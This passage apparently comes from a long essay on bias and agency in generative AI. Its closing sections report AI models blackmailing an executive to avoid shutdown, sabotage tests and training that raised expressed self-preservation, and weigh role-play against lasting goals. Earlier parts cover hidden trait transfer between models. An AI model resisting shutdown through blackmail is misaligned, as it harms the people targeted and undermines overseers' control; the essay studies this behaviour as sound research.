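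The proof covers only one very small training step, while real training takes many. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) extends the explanation by treating the teacher as a nearly random network, whose quirks are meaningful only for a network with the same internal structure. It concludes that the teacher and student must share a starting point.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it is not strictly required. They ran thousands of tests on Pythia, a family of small open models, and counted the students that favored the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did.

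| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is much stronger and more dependable with a shared start. Without one, the effect is usually tiny, although the largest gain in the bottom row was 61 points. Part of the signal is simpler than the word "subliminal" suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each one. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

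#### How robust the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on the details of training. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, subliminal learning was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained the whole model.

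The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student named the wolf as its favorite animal up to 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only about 13% of the time when the researchers removed the prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

Tang and colleagues did find transfer in Pythia when they trained the whole model, so LoRA cannot be the full explanation. The two results come from different models and training settings, and both could hold if full training weakens the effect in some models but still allows it in others. A developer therefore could not safely assume whether transfer would occur.

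Testing only for the teacher's exact trait may also miss related traits that the student has picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that this happens often. For example, a teacher that prefers one color can make a student favor a similar one.

These experiments mostly tested preferences for particular animals, trees and colors, or general misbehavior. They did not test whether a tendency to draw doctors as men or rank one group's résumés higher can pass between models in the same way. If it can, deleting every stereotype from a model's output would not make that output safe for training a closely related model. The developer would also have to know which model produced the data and test that model for bias.

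## The argument that outputs express human choices

People took the photographs, wrote the captions, built the filters, rated the answers and chose the sampling settings behind the skews in generative AI. Some philosophers and social scientists conclude that any attitude a generated text or picture seems to express is a human one. Their argument has a simple core:

1. A model's outputs follow the patterns in its training data.
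2. People made, selected and labeled that data.
3. Whatever intention an output shows therefore belongs to those people.

The argument concludes that a model has only derived agency, meaning that any intention behind an output belongs to the people who built the system, supplied its training data or prompted it. This follows only with the further assumption that a model adds no intention of its own to what people supply. The human origin of the material is not enough, because a child learns every word from other people and then uses those words to say things that nobody taught her.

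### Versions of the argument

In *Creating with an AI*, Jeanjean and Garry interviewed the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who defends this view for art. Millière said that image generators lack intentions and so cannot set out to realize an artistic vision. Artists who use them impose their own intentions, which makes AI art "first and foremost, human art". One way artists do this is by choosing the training data. A generator trained only on early Italian Renaissance portraits can only produce more portraits in that style, so an artist who picks the collection has made an artistic decision before generating anything. Choosing one picture out of hundreds is another artistic decision.

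That argument fits an artist with a hand-picked collection well, but it is less convincing for Stable Diffusion, which learned from pictures gathered by an automatic crawl. Millière also acknowledged that a prompt for a cat on a mat leaves the cat's color, the mat's shape and the camera angle to the algorithm.

Others focus on the assumption that the model adds nothing. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability with no intention to communicate, leaving readers to supply the meaning. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) similarly describes image generators as lacking desires, experience and creativity, but producing results good enough to give the illusion of creative thought.

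Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, bases a version of the argument on human goals instead of data. One example is software that monitors a user's mental health and learns to recognize warning signs that nobody listed in advance. When the signs are unclear, the software may decide to overestimate the risk of self-harm, but that decision only makes sense because the designers want users to seek help. Popa credits such systems with a minimal kind of agency and accepts that they can set smaller goals along the way, but holds that people still set the main goals and bear the moral responsibility.

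This version is harder to refute because it doesn't require outputs to match the training data. But it explains bias poorly. Stable Diffusion's developers wanted pictures that match the prompt, and presumably nobody wanted women to appear in 8.8% of its portraits of doctors. Human goals explain why the software draws a doctor when someone asks for one, but not why the doctor is usually a man.

#### Markets and mirrors

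*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to think of large models as agents. It compares them with print, markets and bureaucracies, which turn what many people know into a form that others can use. Just as a price compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number, a model compresses a huge body of writing and pictures, losing detail along the way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 paper by two of the same authors, calls it a category error to treat these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

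The comparison with markets supports only part of the argument for derived agency. The world price of wheat results from millions of decisions, but nobody sets it. If a model resembles a market, its outputs result from human decisions without expressing anyone's intention.

Farrell and colleagues wrote in early 2025, mainly about models that produce text and pictures on request. They acknowledged that future systems might be more like agents. A model that reads a company's email and decides what to send, as in Anthropic's blackmail tests, is harder to compare with a library catalog.

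People also often compare AI to a mirror, as in the title of the philosopher Shannon Vallor's 2024 book, *The AI Mirror*. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) also suggests that people can see themselves in generative AI. In *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, Cross explains how some artists use it this way, varying the prompt to explore how online culture depicts the world. Sofia Crespo, for instance, generated pictures of endangered and extinct species that look very little like the real ones. Viewers may learn more from them about the pictures available online than about the animals.

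Unlike a mirror, though, an image generator with strong guidance can exaggerate. A mirror can also show people something about themselves that they never chose, such as a coffee stain on their shirt.

### From human origin to human intention

The claim that outputs follow the data is roughly right for many skews. Counts from LAION-400M, for example, predicted much of the variation in how often Stable Diffusion drew women in different roles. Ratings, system prompts and sampling settings also affect the output, but people chose those too, so a defender of the argument can include them.

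Chance and side effects are harder to count as human choices. Random noise determines the color of the cat. Engineers wrote LLaDA's rule for which blanks to fill in first, but presumably none of them expected it to change a character's gender.

The claim that people made, selected and labeled the data is becoming less accurate. A language model graded pages to create the filter for FineWeb-Edu, and OpenAI used earlier models to produce some of GPT-6 Astra's training data. People decided to use those models, which had learned largely from human material, but there are now more steps between the people and the result.

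The argument is weakest where it moves from human-made data to human intention, because people created much of the bias without choosing to. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, quote the philosopher Berys Gaut's example of someone who walks through a studio and knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful picture. Gaut uses the example to argue that creativity requires intention, but it also shows that a person can cause a picture without intending anything by it.

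Photographers have intentions. One may want a portrait for a hospital website and another a souvenir of a brother's graduation. Few mean to say that doctors are men. Their pictures together produce a skew, but their separate intentions do not amount to an intention to produce it.

A model's outputs can still reflect an intention when many of its training texts were written with that intention. Chinese officials scripted news articles to make human readers think well of the government, and a Llama model trained on those articles gave more favorable answers about it.

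#### A bias that nobody wrote

In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson uses a simple program to show how bias can arise without a biased rule. The program predicts from age alone whether a person is good with computers. It uses k-nearest neighbors, a method that finds the k people in the training data closest in age to the new person and assigns the most common label among them. If k is 5 and four of the five people closest in age to a 72-year-old are labeled "bad with computers", the program gives the 72-year-old that label too. The code contains no rule about older people, and with different training data it would give a different answer.

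Johnson describes several ways the data could have become skewed. The programmer might have collected it at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. Or a prejudiced person might have labeled competent older people as bad with computers. Someone made a mistake in both cases, and in the second, the labels also express that person's prejudice.

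But the sample could also be accurate. Older people might really be less practiced with computers, perhaps because society has given them fewer opportunities to learn. The program would then reproduce an inequality with human causes, but it would not express any particular person's attitude.

#### Choices that developers cannot avoid

Developers have to choose what to do about a skew in the data, even if nobody introduced it deliberately. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that values are built into the design of algorithms, using the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

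In an invented example, software labels people in two groups high-risk or low-risk. In both groups, 60% of those labeled high-risk reoffend and 20% of those labeled low-risk do, so each label indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People labeled high-risk | 750 | 250 |
| High-risk labels among people who do not reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

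Someone in group A who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to get the high-risk label as someone in group B who will not reoffend. The developer could use different cut-offs to reduce this gap, but then the labels would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson cites a proof that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, so someone has to decide which form of equality matters more.

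A company that makes an image generator faces a similar decision about doctors, because its default pictures of them cannot both match the American workforce and show equal numbers of women and men. The company may never have discussed which to show, but it settles the question when it releases the product.

### Whether people can intend what they did not foresee

Pearson and colleagues object to derived agency because they think none of the people involved can accurately envision the output. Prompters often type only a few words, and some services have a language model revise even those. Programmers get results they did not foresee, and so do the people who train large general-purpose models. Pearson and colleagues allow that someone who develops or curates a small model and then prompts it may be an exception. Millière's argument suits this kind of artist best.

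However, requiring people to foresee every detail seems too strict. Someone who asks for a cat on a mat intends the cat, even if they didn't expect its stripes. Cross points out that photographers can in principle know exactly how a lens filter will change a picture, while nobody can know exactly what an image generator will do with a prompt. But people with limited control can still intend some of the result. Jason Allen, whose Midjourney image won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, spent hours refining the prompt and then edited the result, so he seems to have intended at least part of it.

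A prompter intends what the prompt specifies and whatever else they knowingly accept when choosing a picture. This is a problem for using derived agency to explain bias, because defaults fill in what the prompt leaves open. For example, a user who types "a portrait photo of a doctor" and gets a man did not specify the doctor's gender.

#### Agency spread across many people

One reply is that the intention is spread across everyone who contributed, rather than belonging to any single person. Noller takes a related view in *Extended human agency*, treating AI as an extension of human agency.

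Pearson and colleagues answer that this conflicts with a growing intuition that the creativity comes from the system. As evidence that people increasingly describe AI as creative, they cite a sharp rise in the phrase "creative AI" in books since about 2017. They acknowledge that this is not conclusive, since some writers may use the phrase while denying that AI is creative. More importantly, how people talk about AI cannot establish whose intention, if anyone's, an output expresses.

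A better objection is that people need a common purpose before they can share an intention. A film crew has a script and a director, so the costume designer and the lighting technician can jointly intend a scene that neither could make alone. The millions of people who posted the pictures in LAION had no common plan, and most had probably never heard of the project, so it makes little sense to say that they jointly intended the dataset's gender balance. A developer's staff is much more like a film crew. Google's employees could jointly intend Gemini to show a wide range of people, even though they did not intend the pictures of multiracial Nazis.

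### The parity objection

Even if biased outputs only reproduced what people had supplied, this would not show that the model lacks agency. Nearly everyone picks up biases from their surroundings, and people are still agents. A recruiter who grew up seeing only male executives may expect an executive to be a man without having decided to. If the recruiter then hires a man because of that expectation, the hire is still the recruiter's choice, even though the expectation came from other people.

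Johnson supports the comparison between people and software by arguing that some human biases work like the one in the nearest-neighbor program. They affect how a person thinks about and treats others, even though the person's mind stores no rule such as "old people are bad with computers". They arise from the way ordinary thinking handles patterns in the surroundings.

Such biases are hard to remove from both people and software because other information can stand in for whatever is removed. If an employer deletes race from job applications, a program or a human reader can still rely on zip codes, which are often correlated with race. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem. Discouraging the use of such clues may make some judgments less accurate, so there is no purely technical solution. These similarities concern how bias arises and operates, so Johnson can accept them without holding that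 software is an agent.

The parity objection defeats one argument against AI agency without showing that AI systems are agents. A badly adjusted bathroom scale also gets its error from a person. To explain why a recruiter is an agent and a scale is not, we have to look at what else each can do. Farrell and colleagues say that people can act on a changing world, revise their ideas in light of evidence and come up with new goals. The recruiter, for example, could meet several women executives, notice the old assumption and drop it.

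Once a defender of derived agency appeals to these abilities, however, the dispute depends on what models can do rather than on where their bias came from. Some models give less stereotyped answers when they reason first, probably because post-training taught them to recognize stereotypes. They got that ability from people, but recruiters also learn much of what they know about fairness from other people.

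Even if people and models absorb influences in similar ways, their use of other people's work may not be equally fair. *AI Art is Theft* argues that an image generator's use of artists' work is worse than the borrowing human artists have always done, because AI developers take the work without consent and the practice distributes benefits and burdens unjustly. Both objections apply whether or not the generator is an agent.

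### Responsibility without intention

Someone may be responsible for a biased output even if nobody intended it. People can be responsible for harm through negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone is responsible for the collision despite not intending it. People can also be responsible because they control the thing that causes the harm.

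In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could create a "responsibility gap". Their makers cannot predict or check everything the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame the makers, and there may be nobody else to blame.

Popa replies that the gap appears only if we look at the machine's operations and ignore what people built it to do. On this view, we should ask whether the machine served that purpose and whether it broke other norms. In one example, a robot toy learns to run around an apartment and injures a child. The toy was serving its purpose of entertaining the child, but its designers also had a duty to consider safety. Institutions that approved the toy may share the responsibility.

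Popa accepts that designers cannot anticipate everything and should not be blamed for what they could not fully control. There might therefore be nobody to blame for a new kind of failure, although the designers would still have to fix it. But lopsided pictures of doctors are now a known problem, so this exception does not cover them.

The difficulty of foreseeing an output also matters much less for responsibility than for intention. Nobody at an AI company can predict whether the next portrait of a doctor will show a woman, but the company can generate a few hundred portraits and count how many do, which is enough to foresee the problem and consider what to do about it.

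Responsibility should then depend on what each person or organization could have known and changed.

| Who | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer or web author | Their own work | Whether and how to publish it |
| Maker of a dataset | Who appears in it and who is missing | Sources, filters and captions |
| Developer of a model | Typical outputs for common prompts | Training data, ratings, default settings and the decision to release |
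| Company that offers a product | Outputs under its own instructions | System prompt, filters and warnings |
| User | The text or pictures in front of them | The prompt and what to publish |

Developers usually have the most knowledge and control. A user who generates one picture cannot see a skew that appears only over hundreds of them. But if a magazine illustrates every article about surgery with a generated picture of a man, its editors can see the skew in their own pages.

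*The Ethics of Generative AI* asks how people should share credit and accountability for outputs. A person's share of the credit can differ from their share of the accountability. Someone who typed a four-word prompt deserves little credit for the resulting picture, but may be fully responsible for publishing it with a false caption.

#### Blaming the internet or the machine

Attributing an output to people in general may draw attention away from the particular people who could have prevented it. Anthropic faced this criticism after trying to explain why Claude had blackmailed people in tests. The company wrote on X that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". Vermes suggested in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* that Anthropic should take responsibility instead of blaming everything humanity has written.

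That is right about who should answer for the model. Anthropic controlled Claude's training, while science fiction writers had no control over it and could not have known what a company would do with their stories. But explaining what caused a behavior does not necessarily excuse it. In the same statement, Anthropic acknowledged that its post-training had not improved the behavior, and in its longer account it says that a gap in its own safety training was largely responsible.

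Microsoft had offered a similar explanation in 2016 for Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users it talked to. As Johnson recounts, Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because it was endorsing Nazi ideology and harassing people. The company said Tay's inappropriate responses reflected the kinds of conversations some users were having with it. Those users may well have been trying to corrupt the bot, in which case they share the blame, but Microsoft had still let a public chatbot learn from strangers.

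Companies could also try to shift responsibility onto the AI system. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. Legal personhood does not always do this. A company is a legal person, and its directors can still be personally liable for some of their decisions. But if a law made a chatbot liable for its own discriminatory advice, the developer would probably still have to pay the damages and retrain the model, and the law could have held the developer responsible from the start.

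## The argument that the system has agency of its own

Some writers argue that a generative system is an agent of some kind because the system itself determines whatever people leave unspecified. When a model generates a portrait of a doctor as a man, for example, nobody drew that doctor or told the model to make him a man, and even the engineers who built the model could not have predicted the picture.

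Whether this shows that the system has agency depends on what an agent must be able to do. Some philosophers require conscious intention, while others require little more than effective action. A system could meet the weaker standard without having anything like an attitude toward doctors.

### What agency requires

#### Conscious intention

In the debate on creativity, Pearson and colleagues call the most demanding standard the Intentional Agency Condition, which requires a creator to act on goals that it consciously represents and desires. Gaut's spilled paint fails this condition, and so does a tree. Gaut argues that a tree can grow an elegant canopy of leaves but isn't acting, because it has no beliefs or desires.

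Stokes and Paul apply the condition to computers in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*. They recall Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Their own objection is that "creative" is a term of praise, and praise makes no sense for something that isn't responsible for what it produces, such as water freezing into a snowflake. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore likewise argue in *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy.

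Biased training data count neither for nor against agency in this sense. A person who grew up with stereotypes is still conscious, and balanced data would not make a model conscious. But training on human writing does make a model's account of its own intentions weaker evidence that it has them. A model that has learned from millions of people's accounts of their intentions can produce a similar one whether or not it has intentions. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to explain how it had written a poem. It replied that it had opted for an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB.

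#### Goals that help predict behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. He held that if the predictions are good, the talk of goals is justified. This test does not involve looking for conscious states.

Dung gives a more exact account in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, where a system has a goal, in a minimal sense, if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and keeps aiming for it when something interferes. Saying that a chess program wants to capture the queen helps predict its moves, but it adds nothing to say that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right.

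By this test, Stable Diffusion has no goal of drawing male doctors. Its default changed when the prompt asked for a doctor at work instead of a portrait, or stated a gender. Researchers can also predict such defaults fairly well from counts in the training data, without assuming a goal. The evidence about biased data is therefore evidence against a goal behind this skew, but not against every goal. Dung suggests that large language models have the goal of predicting text accurately. A system with that goal would reproduce stereotypes as a by-product.

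Goal-directedness is one of five dimensions of agency in Dung's account, along with autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. ChatGPT scores poorly on autonomy because it waits for a prompt. A model that can send email has more effect on the world than one that only writes text for a person to act on, even if both learned from the same data.

Dung's account is deliberately neutral about where an agent comes from, so the human origin of training data does not count against a system's agency. Dung also regards a system as more autonomous if it can develop goals that its designers did not give it, so an unintended bias learned from the data could count slightly in favor of agency if it amounted to a goal.

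#### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, assesses agency by how a system learned as well as by what it does. On this account, an agent has learned to produce its outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet, an image classifier, did not learn this way. It guessed a label for each training picture and adjusted itself toward the correct one, but its guess did not affect which picture came next. By contrast, a program that learns to play a video game from the score has to take later effects into account, because each move changes the situation it faces next.

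Q-learning is one method for training such a program. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from action a in situation s. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a coin earns 1 point, a key earns nothing, and opening a door with the key earns 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program applies each correction in full. After it first opens the door, its estimate for that action rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. Its estimate for picking up the key is now higher than its estimate for taking the coin, although the key itself earns nothing.

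A base language model is not an agent on this account, because its predictions during pretraining do not affect the text it sees next. Butlin also denies agency to a program that learns by copying the moves of a reward-trained player, even if it plays identically. The player learned from how useful each move was, while the copy learned only to match the player's moves. A base model resembles the copy because much of the web text it learns from records people pursuing goals. Dung's minimal test would treat the two programs alike because it depends on behavior.

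Post-training may change this conclusion. When developers reward a chatbot for a good answer, each token affects what the chatbot can write next, and the reward depends on the whole sequence, which seems to meet Butlin's condition. But if the whole answer counts as a single action, the task looks more like choosing among slot machines, which Butlin says is not enough for agency because the choice doesn't change the situation. The case is clearer for models rewarded over many steps of a task. Some reward-trained systems may even have more than minimal agency. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that those using a model of their environment to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

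On this account, agency depends on how a system learns, so biased data are again not evidence for or against it. But the account does distinguish two sources of bias. In pretraining, the model copies frequencies in its data. In training on human ratings, it learns to produce what earns a higher score, such as portraits of conventionally attractive people if raters reward them. This second kind of bias is closer to something an agent does, although people still chose the reward.

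#### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi sets a lower standard for agency. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a summary of a Floridi lecture, describes AI as separating successful agency from intelligence. AI systems can solve problems and have serious consequences without understanding or intending anything. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), Floridi calls this "Artificial Agency" and distinguishes it from the purposes of living things, mechanical determinism and human intention.

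On Floridi's account, a hiring tool can be an agent whether or not its training data are biased. Calling it an agent is useful to a regulator who cares about what the tool does, but it does not show that the tool has an attitude toward applicants, because the account does not require agents to have attitudes.

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is not a property inside a system but arises in social interactions, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also warn that companies may have an incentive to promote the idea of AI agents, since it can move blame from developers to an opaque network. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the word in a press release, but the companies' claims could still be true. Researchers can test whether a system keeps pursuing some state when conditions change, whatever people call it.

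### Creativity without intention

Creativity is the clearest case in which these standards lead to different conclusions. The Intentional Agency Condition rules out accidents, such as a spill of paint. A generated picture of a cat isn't an accident in the same way, because the system produces another cat if the user asks again.

Langland-Hassan argues that something can be unintended without being an accident. A guitar tuned to an open chord produces harmonious notes when strummed, although it has no intentions. Training similarly tunes a network's millions of parameters, as genes and experience tune a songwriter. Neil Young has said that he stops writing when he starts to think, and Paul Simon has said that he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. If their best lines come without conscious intention, requiring such intention for creativity would exclude some of the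 clearest human examples.

An obvious reply is that Young intended to write a song, even if he did not plan its lines, whereas a guitar has no intentions. Xie (2025), in *Human Creativity and AI*, suggests that the two views can fit together, with intention shaping a work at the start and spontaneity taking over during the process. On that view, the songwriters' remarks show that an artist need not intend every detail, but they do not show that art can be made with no intention at all.

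Learned bias fits the idea of tuning well. Stable Diffusion systematically underrepresented women in its portraits of doctors, apparently without anyone intending it. But tuning proves little about agency, since a guitar, which has none, is also consistently wrong when one string is flat.

Pearson and colleagues think Langland-Hassan's account is on the right track but incomplete. One good result from a tuned system could still be luck, and a machine that produced the same painting forever would not be creative. They therefore propose that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and non-randomly. The person who knocked over the paint lacks this ability, as does a monkey that eventually types a good poem.

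On this view, a stated intention is evidence of the ability but isn't required for it. Other evidence includes repeated success, some controlled unpredictability, design for the purpose, and adjustment when something goes wrong. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but *Wuthering Heights* required planning and many smaller creative successes, so we can infer that she could have written another. Pearson and colleagues suggest that praising a model as creative expresses approval of what it can do, without implying that it deserves credit.

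Their case rests largely on how people now use the word "creative", which is weak support because people also use it loosely. The definition is still useful because it replaces a question about hidden intentions with one that researchers can investigate. Langland-Hassan cites a study in which GPT-4 took a standard creativity test eight times. Its best results matched or beat the best of 24 undergraduates on fluency, flexibility and originality. This would not satisfy defenders of a stricter standard. Brainard argues in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that creativity requires curiosity as well as agency, and that current AI has neither.

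Biased training data can be evidence against a model's creative ability when it makes the outputs repetitive. A model that draws every dancer as a woman lacks variety as well as being unrepresentative. But Langland-Hassan also worries that models trained on nearly everything online lack an individual perspective, and suggests that a narrow, carefully chosen collection might supply one. A strong slant in the data could then make a model seem more like an artist, though it would also strengthen the case for crediting the person who chose the collection.

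Neither side of this debate lets us infer intention from a creative-looking picture. Pearson and colleagues hold that a picture can be creative without intention, while those who think creativity requires intention have to establish the intention before calling the picture creative.

### From "no single source" to "the model created it"

Attribution decay can seem to be another argument for AI agency. If removing any one artist's work from the training data leaves a generated picture almost unchanged, no single artist can claim the picture, and the model looks like the only possible author left.

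But the artists may have shaped the picture together. Singers may change a folk song over three centuries until no line belongs to any one of them, though the song is still their work. As with the photographs of male doctors, a test that removes one source at a time cannot detect this joint influence.

A traceable influence also does not rule out a contribution by the person or system that used it. Langland-Hassan gives the example of Bob Dylan, whose songs are still his own even though Woody Guthrie's influence on them is easy to hear.

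Langland-Hassan also argues that generative models cannot be making collages, because they store statistical relationships instead of texts and pictures. That is too strong a claim about what they can produce, since a model can reproduce a memorized passage without storing it in a separate file.

A better argument for the system's contribution would describe what the system did. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself and used strategies that experts did not recognize. It learned to favor moves because they led to wins, not just because people often played them. This would be evidence of learning from consequences even if someone traced AlphaGo's opening moves to old games.

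### From "it came from stories" to "there is no goal"

The second inference draws the opposite conclusion, that a system lacks agency if its behavior comes from its training data. Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail in tests to text about evil AI. On the simplest reading, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the model had learned a pattern and the test matched it, and the behavior was not mysterious in the way a real goal would be.

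An origin in stories does not rule out a goal. Don Quixote learned from romances that a knight should fight giants, and fighting giants then became his goal. What the origin does is weaken the evidence that the behavior provides. In terms of odds,

odds of a goal after the test = odds before × P(blackmail | goal) / P(blackmail | no goal)

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a goal of avoiding shutdown. If models with the goal blackmail someone in 90% of runs and models without it do so in 5%, one case of blackmail raises the chance to 67%. If we then learn that stories in the training data lead models without the goal to blackmail someone in 80% of runs, the chance falls to 11%. The explanation from stories cancels almost all of the increase, but it doesn't rule out the goal.

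#### The role-play reading

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the fullest argument against inferring goals from such behavior. A base model continues a text in the way its training data make likely. If the text describes a helpful assistant, the model plays one. If the conversation starts to resemble a story about an AI under threat, the model plays the threatened AI instead, because rogue machines that defend themselves are common in science fiction.

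Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can answer each question without choosing one, as long as its answers are consistent. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. They think the chatbot's character is just as unsettled, and becomes more definite as the conversation rules out alternatives. In their view, the underlying model has no agenda of its own behind the characters it produces.

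Grosse and colleagues found that when an early AI assistant played a superintelligent AI or one obsessed with making paperclips, the most influential training passages for their largest model were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. They take this as evidence of imitation, but note that many mechanisms could produce role-play. A network might imitate a character's sentences, or it might learn to work out what someone with that character's goals would do.

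The argument is weaker for current chatbots. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and said the effect of fine-tuning was unclear, since it might blur the line between the model and its characters. They also cited evidence that some training on human ratings made models express a stronger desire for self-preservation. Later training could turn a role that a model sometimes plays into the way it nearly always behaves.

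A stable role begins to look like a goal in Dung's sense. If a system avoids shutdown in many situations and finds another way when its first attempt fails, treating shutdown avoidance as its goal helps predict what it will do, wherever that goal came from. A defender of the role-play reading can answer that the goal belongs to the character. The disagreement then depends on whether the behavior continues when the character changes.

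#### How to tell them apart

Shanahan and colleagues suggest two simple checks for why a model says something false. If researchers regenerate an answer many times and it varies widely, the model is probably making things up. If the answer stays the same, they can ask the question in other contexts, because a model playing a deceptive character has to tell different people different things. Varying the blackmail scenario in similar ways could distinguish three explanations, though a real model's behavior might fall between them.

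| Change to the scenario | A fixed script | A role suggested by the prompt | A lasting goal of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail can no longer prevent the shutdown | Still blackmails | Probably stops | Stops |
| There is no affair, but there are other ways to prevent the shutdown | No blackmail and no substitute | May try another way | Tries another way |
| The AI has a different name and personality | Little change | Large change | Little change |
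| The dramatic details are gone | Stops | Mostly stops | Continues |

The first row adapts a test from animal psychology called outcome devaluation, which Dung recommends for telling goals from habits. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then make the food unappealing. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing to get the food, and if it continues, it was pressing out of habit.

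A self-preservation goal also requires something definite to preserve. Shanahan and colleagues list several candidates for a chatbot, including the hardware, the program serving all its users, and the single conversation in progress. If a model protected one of these in one scenario and sacrificed it for another in the next, playing a role would explain its behavior better than a goal of self-preservation would.

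#### What the results suggest

In the original blackmail test, according to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Such consistent results rule out random invention, but repeating one scenario mostly measures how strongly that scenario leads models to blackmail. The test also gave the models a goal, so a model might have resisted the shutdown to complete its assignment, with no separate goal of surviving.

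In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI was called Claude. A lasting goal should not depend much on a name, so this result favors role-play as an explanation. But the model still misbehaved to some extent under that name, so the character explains only part of the result.

Retraining has removed the behavior from this test. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. Earlier models may still have had a goal, because training can remove a goal as well as a role. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments are more informative. They found that examples of good behavior in very similar situations helped only a little unless the examples also explained the AI's values. If the model had been following a fixed script, such similar examples should have easily overwritten it, so it had probably learned something broader,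 either a general idea of how an AI behaves or a goal.

Whether a threatening email comes from a role the assistant is playing or from a goal that persists across roles matters little to the person who receives it. It matters more to a developer trying to prevent further threats. Teaching the assistant a different character may be enough if the behavior depends on a role, but if the same goal operates behind many characters, a new character could leave that goal in place and make it harder to notice.
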